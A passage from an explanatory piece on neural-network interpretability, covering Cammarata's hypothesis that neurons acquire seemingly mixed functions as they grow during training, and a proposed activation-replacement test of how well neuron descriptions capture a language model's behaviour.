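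Cammarata attributes much of the apparent confusion to the way neurons grow during training. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated patterns. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. The percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on how strong an activation must be to count and how broadly one defines a single job.

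The two positions are compatible because what each neuron does doesn't determine how the neurons work together. For example, most neurons in Nanda and colleagues' transformer fitted a simple formula, but it remained unclear how they multiplied waves together.

Researchers could test descriptions of a large language model's neurons the way Nanda and colleagues tested theirs, by replacing each neuron's activation with the value its description predicts. Running this test on ordinary text would measure how much of the model's behavior the descriptions capture.
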